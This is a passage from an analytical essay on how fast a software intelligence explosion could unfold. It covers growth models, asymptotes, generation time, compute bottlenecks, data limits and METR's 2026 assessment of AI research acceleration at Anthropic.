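An explosion's size depends on more than *r*. The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also includes the initial speed-up and how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. The explosion begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is 900 times as much labour. Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden estimate that this would make software progress only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, partly because the company has no more chips for experiments than before.

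Their range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before reaching its limit. In the model, *r* falls each time its efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

Their 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year refers to progress from software and computing power combined. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, matching three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. They give a 40% chance of this happening within four months, and about a 10% chance of ten years of overall progress in the same time. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless researchers find a major new approach to AI.

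*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* illustrates three years of progress with the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and the similar gap between ChatGPT's first model and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But its authors don't put much faith in the exact probabilities. The distance to the limit on efficiency is especially uncertain. The paper estimates that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and its estimate of the further gains comes largely from asking people to guess. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty about this limit was much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

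### Explosive growth without an asymptote

All these calculations assume that the rate of improvement is proportional to some power of *A*. There is no strong reason to expect such a tidy relationship, so Ord asks what happens if the rate is any function *f*(*A*). A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. The time to reach infinity is therefore

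∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*),

where the integral runs from the starting value of *A* to infinity. If *f*(*A*) is always positive and the integral is finite, there is an asymptote. If the integral is infinite, *A* may grow extremely fast but never reaches infinity at any particular date.

In the worked example with β at 0.3, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last, so the total time for all the doublings is finite. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A* instead and *A* starts at 2, the second doubling takes a little over half as long as the first, and the third a little over a third as long as the first. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, so there is no asymptote. *A* still eventually overtakes every exponential. It reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

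Ord suggests how growth could be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues it can learn from, the total rate is proportional to *A* log *A*. This is a special case, and the result would not hold if there were a small amount of duplicated work. For a simpler example, suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after that. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential but have no asymptote.

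Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an asymptote, because whether there is one depends on the whole curve. A value of *m* above 1 over the measured range is evidence, though limited, that growth will keep speeding up. I expect this uncertainty to matter less for takeoff speed than for the mathematics, because a millionfold improvement in a few months would affect people in much the same way with or without an asymptote.

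The scale of measurement also affects the answer. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. A value of *m* therefore means little unless we specify what *A* measures. Switching to a logarithmic scale can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower, though it can't remove an asymptote.

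On some scales, even a real asymptote may not imply extreme overall ability. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. This becomes infinite if the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, though it could still be worse than people at everything else. He has a similar worry about the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

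### Generation time

The equations above also assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a better training method discovered by an AI doesn't make AI more capable until somebody trains a new system with it. Progress therefore comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time.

Whether growth is continuous or happens in rounds makes a large difference. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. *A* grows to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. If each round takes six months, this takes two and a half years. With the same numbers, the continuous equation reaches infinity after six months, when *A* has only reached 2 in the version with rounds.

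If every round takes the same length of time, there is no asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that an asymptote requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, the rounds shrink too slowly and there is no asymptote, however much each round adds. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, there is an asymptote even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*.

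Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with six-month rounds, the growth from 1,806 to more than 3 million happens in one round but amounts to nearly 11 doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Someone who looked only at the doubling time might think each round took 17 days instead of six months.

Ord thinks generation time will probably reach a minimum. He describes a takeoff that starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, and then settles into much faster exponential growth before levelling off. The speed of that later growth depends heavily on the minimum length of a round. If every round improves AI by 10%, AI improves about threefold in a year with month-long rounds, about 140-fold with week-long rounds, and, unless it reaches a ceiling first, more than a million billionfold with day-long rounds.

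Training takes up a large part of the generation time for today's leading models, whose main training phase can occupy a large data centre for months. How long training takes depends on the design as well as the hardware. A system that could learn continuously from its own research might not need a separate training phase. Two designs could therefore have the same *r* and take off at very different speeds.

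Some rounds of improvement are much shorter than a training run. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Other rounds are far longer, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. A forecaster needs to know which kind of round produces most of the improvement, and that may well vary between designs.

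Eth and Davidson argue that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, they can use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective compute. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. But using efficiency gains to shorten training leaves less for improving the systems, so progress speeds up less than it otherwise would. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the step from fully automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

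These estimates help, but they assume that training can keep getting shorter, and no general growth equation gives a limit on how short it can get. Ord suggests that policymakers could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly those times are shrinking for existing designs.

### More copies or a more capable system

The standard model also treats more efficient software as equivalent to more researchers. If *A* doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies, and in the model enough copies can make up for any lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Yudkowsky made much the same point about chimpanzees and human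 researchers.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on them. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work, people have to do the rest, and no amount of one kind of work can replace another. Infinitely many copies of the AI would then make research at most ten times as fast. Progress in efficiency alone eventually stalls because people can't keep up with their share.

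Progress in capability alone stalls for a different reason. As AI takes over more tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power across them, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress, each with its own version of *r* above 1.

For efficiency, he estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has been growing about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of these rates on a logarithmic scale, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests to estimate how quickly AI is taking over the remaining human work. The return for capability is 3.45. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, although the ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52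 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. The exercise is more useful for finding which number matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other numbers together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

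Existing estimates of that rate, measured logarithmically, differ more than tenfold. One, based on the prices of running openly available models, implies that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year. Another, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, is about 9% a year. The two estimates partly measure different things, so more data of the same kind won't necessarily make them agree.

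Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It also assumes that people always do some share of the research, so it can't describe full automation. And it treats an AI that does a task better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. If an AI became far better than people at choosing which research to pursue, progress might be much faster than the model implies.

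We can put his efficiency estimates into the earlier worked example, keeping λ at 0.6 and the tenfold initial speed-up, and assuming that capability keeps pace. A return of 0.45 gives no asymptote, a return of 1.07 gives one after about 2.3 years, and a return of 2.52 gives one after about three months. Each forecast is sound if its assumptions hold, and none requires knowing the AI's design. Choosing between them requires a more precise measurement of the return. Even then, the three-month forecast can't be right if each new version of the AI takes four months to train.

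## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, so AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. The standard growth model includes only the researchers. But a software intelligence explosion can keep going only if AI's extra thinking makes up for the shortage of chips for experiments.

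Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, and one in 20 leads to an improvement. AI then gives it a thousand times as many ideas, but it can still run only 100 experiments a month. Even if the AI chooses so well that every experiment succeeds, the company gets 100 improvements a month instead of five. To make progress more than 20 times as fast, it needs bigger improvements, experiments that use less computing power, or ideas that it can adopt without an experiment.

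### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use a number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), to describe how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. With equal weights on computing power *K* and research labour *L*, the standard formula for research output is

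*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *F* = √(*K* × *L*). The table shows the factor by which research output rises as labour grows, if both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays there.

| Elasticity | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
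| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as much labour only doubles research output, and a billion times as much raises it barely more. At an elasticity of 2, the same thousandfold increase raises output 266 times. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, 32 times the output makes progress only about 8 times as fast.

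The elasticity, σ, also determines how high the returns to software research, *r*, must be for an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions. If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41%, so *r* has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling, and growth can't keep speeding up unless ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers would also set off an explosion.

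Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI. If σ is 1, that share is also computing's weight in the formula, and *r* has to be above 3. None of their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning or language models is that high.

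### The same data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research computing, and that AI did none of the research before 2025. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If σ is high, the companies should have responded by using a lot more computing per researcher:

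ln(computing per researcher) = σ × ln(wage/price of computing) + constant.

The study took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. It had no direct figures for research computing, so it relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

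This calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can replace computing fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu then changed only their measure of research computing, counting how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. If a company's research computing and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only the same number of these experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If labour and computing are weighted equally, a thousand times as much labour would multiply research output by about 330 in the first version and not increase it at all in the second.

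The results conflict because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. The companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If they needed calculations, that share was going to something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that computing replaces labour well. If they needed frontier experiments, it was going to something whose price was rising faster than wages, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

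Economic theory is compatible with both versions. Which is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment, which is a fact about machine learning. It may also vary between AI designs, since some may behave much more predictably than others as they grow. The sceptics have a point here, because even with a perfect record of past research, we might not be able to predict how much computing power research on a new kind of AI will need.

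The statistics don't settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it did so completely. The second version, however, rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research to training computing, so they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

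Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of research to training computing, one to three, is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The two figures may define research differently, and an error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect either estimate of σ. A change in the ratio over the years would affect the estimates, but outsiders don't know whether the ratio changed.

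Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the second version, whose estimates never came close to 1, but the first version is less stable than they suggest. It gave 2.30 for DeepMind alone, 1.49 for the years from 2020, and 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, although a high one of around 300 times with equal weights. The analysis uses fewer than 30 observations, each covering one company in one year.

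### Do the experiments have to be large?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of computing power probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion until its late stages. Sceptics often use estimates from other industries of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about five or six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, because researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make the code more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

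The sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and that efficiency gains don't allow more of these experiments because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer experiments of this kind, yet algorithms kept improving.

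This would be a strong reply if researchers had achieved the improvement with fewer and fewer large experiments. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales. Measured progress may therefore have continued largely because companies kept making their training runs bigger, which they couldn't do for long on a fixed stock of chips.

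Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing researchers had used to develop 36 improvements found in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them on eight high-end chips. This supports Davidson, but the count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most computing to find and test. Barnett also found that, among the improvements that used significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year. The list contains only ideas that worked, so it leaves out the computing that developers used to test ideas that failed.

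If Barnett and Josephson are both right, AI researchers short of chips would find plenty of small improvements but have trouble finding large ones. A model of research with a single elasticity can't represent this difference. On the other side, Davidson argues that only one route to better AI has to avoid the compute bottleneck. If better scaffolding or small experiments are enough, it doesn't matter that other routes need huge training runs.

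Davidson guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this partly on how fast he thinks AI would progress if companies had unlimited superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. He finds it implausible that progress would be less than ten times as fast as today, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than 30 times as fast. This is an intuition about an extreme case, though he discussed it with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the limit is lower. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite any bottleneck.

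He also says that the difference between 0.83 and 1 doesn't matter much until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. That slightly understates the difference, since by then research output has grown 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, output grows 20-fold and 316-fold respectively.

### Extrapolating to a thousand times more labour

Economists usually estimate elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate from that to an explosion, where labour might grow by many orders of magnitude.

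The ratio of computing power to researchers has at least changed more in AI research than comparable ratios have in most industries. A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimates that computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, while research labour at the frontier grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. On these figures, computing power per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. Having a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips would reverse only part of that rise, and people have already made progress in AI with that little computing power each.

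But they were working on much smaller models. If small experiments are informative, their experience suggests that AI researchers with few chips each could do well. If only experiments near the frontier count, we can learn little from it, because a researcher's modest share of the chips in 2013 was enough to train something close to the best model of the time, which is no longer true. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates also differ over whether experiments need to be near the frontier.

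The commenter also shows that the formula can give absurd results over a wide range. In a world whose chips performed one operation every ten seconds, an economist who assumed a low elasticity could conclude that chips performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would make AI progress only about four times as fast. But nobody could train a modern model on the slow chips at all. A constant elasticity may be a decent approximation only near the present mix of inputs. Whitfill has agreed that σ may change over time, in which case progress might explode for a while and then fizzle out as σ fell below 1.

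Human data also describe the effect of hiring more people, not of making everybody cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but they suggest that adding a thousand ordinary researchers could have a very different effect from adding a few brilliant ones, even with the same chips.

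A large workforce may need time as well as computing power. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that whether an explosion happens depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. Nobody could estimate that limit from the past growth of AI companies, because they have never had more researchers than they could use.

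### Experiments on the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics, and they call for experiments. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. Another would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in large ones. The second needs a frontier-sized training run, so very few organisations could do it. One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the actual tasks, such as its inability to keep learning on the job.

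Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive and suggest randomising labour as well as computing power. Because randomising human labour would be expensive, they propose using AI labour instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

The survey would probably reveal little about σ. In the table, doubling the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could reliably tell these apart. The difference is larger with ten times the labour, when output rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2. A company is unlikely to hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could run ten times as many AI agents, so the version with AI labour is the most promising of the three.

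Researchers have begun to build tests of whether AI agents can make up for scarce computing power. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Changing only the budget shows how much the agent's results depend on resources. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI gets 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip and decides which experiments to run, while a second AI writes and runs the code. Comparing its results with those of human experts on the same task should show how much good judgement helps when computing is scarce.

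There is already some evidence that thinking can replace experiments on a small scale. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports that an AI agent that plans its research carefully can match or beat other approaches with fewer attempts. Planning accounts for 38% of the text the system processes and generates. AI researchers also run on chips, so if the number of chips is fixed, using more of them for planning leaves fewer for experiments.

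METR (2026) has proposed comparing people and AI by total cost, including the computing for experiments, to find the budget above which people become better value than AI. Its first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

All of these tests use small models or small budgets. They can show that careful thought saves computing power in a contest like the speedrun. But the dispute over σ is mostly about whether an algorithm that wins there will also work in a training run a million times larger, which these tests can't show. No company appears to have published the randomised experiment that Ho and Whitfill asked for.

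### Data and feedback from the world

An AI company also needs data to train its models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, a company could have ample chips and brilliant AI researchers and still have to wait for data.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) gives arguments on both sides of whether a shortage of data would slow AI progress. AI can produce good training data for mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. It can write many problems, attempt them, check its solutions, and keep only those that pass. Companies also build virtual environments in which AI learns from rewards, much as AlphaZero mastered chess by playing itself. Davidson thinks AI researchers would soon find a way to learn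 from far less data, since a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. An AI that can learn many digital jobs quickly would then need little real-world data to learn physical ones.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research institute GovAI, doubts that a takeoff would go so quickly. He argues that AI research itself depends on skills that nobody has written down, such as running a huge computing cluster or co-ordinating dozens of projects, and that more efficient learning doesn't help if the data don't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks delays like this would stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers,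 says this work depends on a few human experts and warns that anyone who rushes it will "just produce slop".

McIntyre describes how companies make data in 2026, so his evidence is most relevant to the start of a takeoff. Davidson relies on a learning method that nobody has found yet. The example of the teenager shows that such a method is possible, but not how long it would take to discover. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new approaches to AI.

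The shortage could also limit some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not at most other valuable work. Algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating for a time without producing an AI that is vastly superhuman in general. Someone who measured only that progress would see a hard takeoff, even though the AI might not have become much better at work such as running a hospital.

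### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, combines several of these obstacles in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI. But for this to become an explosion, he says, AI must be able to keep improving itself, each improvement must lead to a larger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential.

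His first reason is that AI is best at improving one measurable thing at a time, such as a model's score on a test. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together in one model, and an improvement in one score can make the model worse elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues give an equation that shows how this could limit progress. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computing a model needs. If AI cuts the computing for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the model becomes only twice as efficient.

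Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. This limit would matter less if AI could set the tasks itself, but Lambert thinks AI would soon reach the same limit, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. That is plausible for current models, and researchers could test it by measuring how much the ideas of a thousand agents overlap.

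Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that a company would give AI models billions of dollars' worth of computing and let them run their own experiments from start to finish. He calls this a fairly small source of friction, but one that better models will never remove. Owners, however, could remove it more quickly than the other sources of friction if they came to trust an AI's judgement about experiments more than their own.

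## What measurements of existing AI systems have shown

By 2026 several companies were using AI systems for part of their AI research and knew how much computing power each system used. If takeoff speed was so hard to forecast because there was no design to examine, people who can examine these systems should now be starting to agree on a forecast.

This test is a little unfair to the sceptics, who were talking about an AI that improves itself without people, which nobody has built. Most forecasters also can't examine existing designs, because companies keep them secret. But METR has seen much of what one leading company knows. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its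 models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Inside Anthropic

The estimate relies mainly on benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into a single number, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

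Some of the models behind METR's figure are not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone would still be consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change of pace.

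The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

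A ratio like this is very sensitive to its starting rate. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the true starting rate was 13.5 points, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before without the other causes, instead of about 1.9 times. METR had no comparable company doing the same research without AI, so it judged AI's share from interviews, surveys and the other causes it could rule out. It is confident, for example, that training compute did not start growing faster. But it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

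A new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). This kind of acceleration could stop once developers have taken full advantage of the method.

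### Twelve times as productive?

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimates for Claude Mythos 5 were about half as high. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

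Even so, it matters a lot whether the figure is roughly right. In the formula for research output with equal weights on labour and computing power, 12 times the labour gives 1.8 times the output if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 3.5 times if it is 1. If the staff are right and research is now going about twice as fast, computing power may be a severe bottleneck, and the company may already be close to the most that extra labour can achieve. If the staff are only four times as productive, an elasticity of 1 would also double output, and extra labour could keep raising output without limit. A measured doubling is consistent with both cases, which imply very different takeoffs.

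METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. METR had internal data on training, computing and algorithmic efficiency, so its uncertainty suggests that forecasting can still be hard when there is a design to examine.

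Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

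METR reached its own conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, though it did receive free use of Anthropic's models. But the benchmark scores, staff surveys and computing data used in the assessment all came from Anthropic, and METR acknowledges that the public has to trust it more than would be ideal.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic had published a lower estimate in August, when its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

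The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But a reader of the public report could have concluded that the figure was 1.3 or 1.5. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

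In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. That report drew on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR believed something like this was happening.

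Anthropic's other widely quoted measure is an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The company put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

The share of work that AI leads does not determine how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup can be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because AI may lead a task without doing it any faster than a person would.

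We also can't tell from the index when AI will lead all the research. Its two published figures, 1% in February and 26% in August, fit a straight line as well as they fit the S-shaped curve that often describes how a new technology spreads. The share would reach 51% the following February on the straight line and about 92% on the S-shaped curve. The economics of the remaining work may matter more than either curve, because the last tasks to be automated are often the hardest for AI.

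Anthropic has also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a short piece in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The effect on the company could be smaller, because its researchers also share a limited number of chips.

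### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Whether a company's pace of research will keep rising depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this effect in September 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Their basic model has two feedback effects. Better algorithms affect how hard it is to find further ones, usually by making it harder. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research. An elasticity measures each link in the loop, meaning the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Growth accelerates on its own when

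direct effect of algorithms on research + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

The left-hand side plays the same role as the growth exponent *m*. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it exceeds 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculated from engineers' reports of how much AI helped them that the actual gain per point had been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

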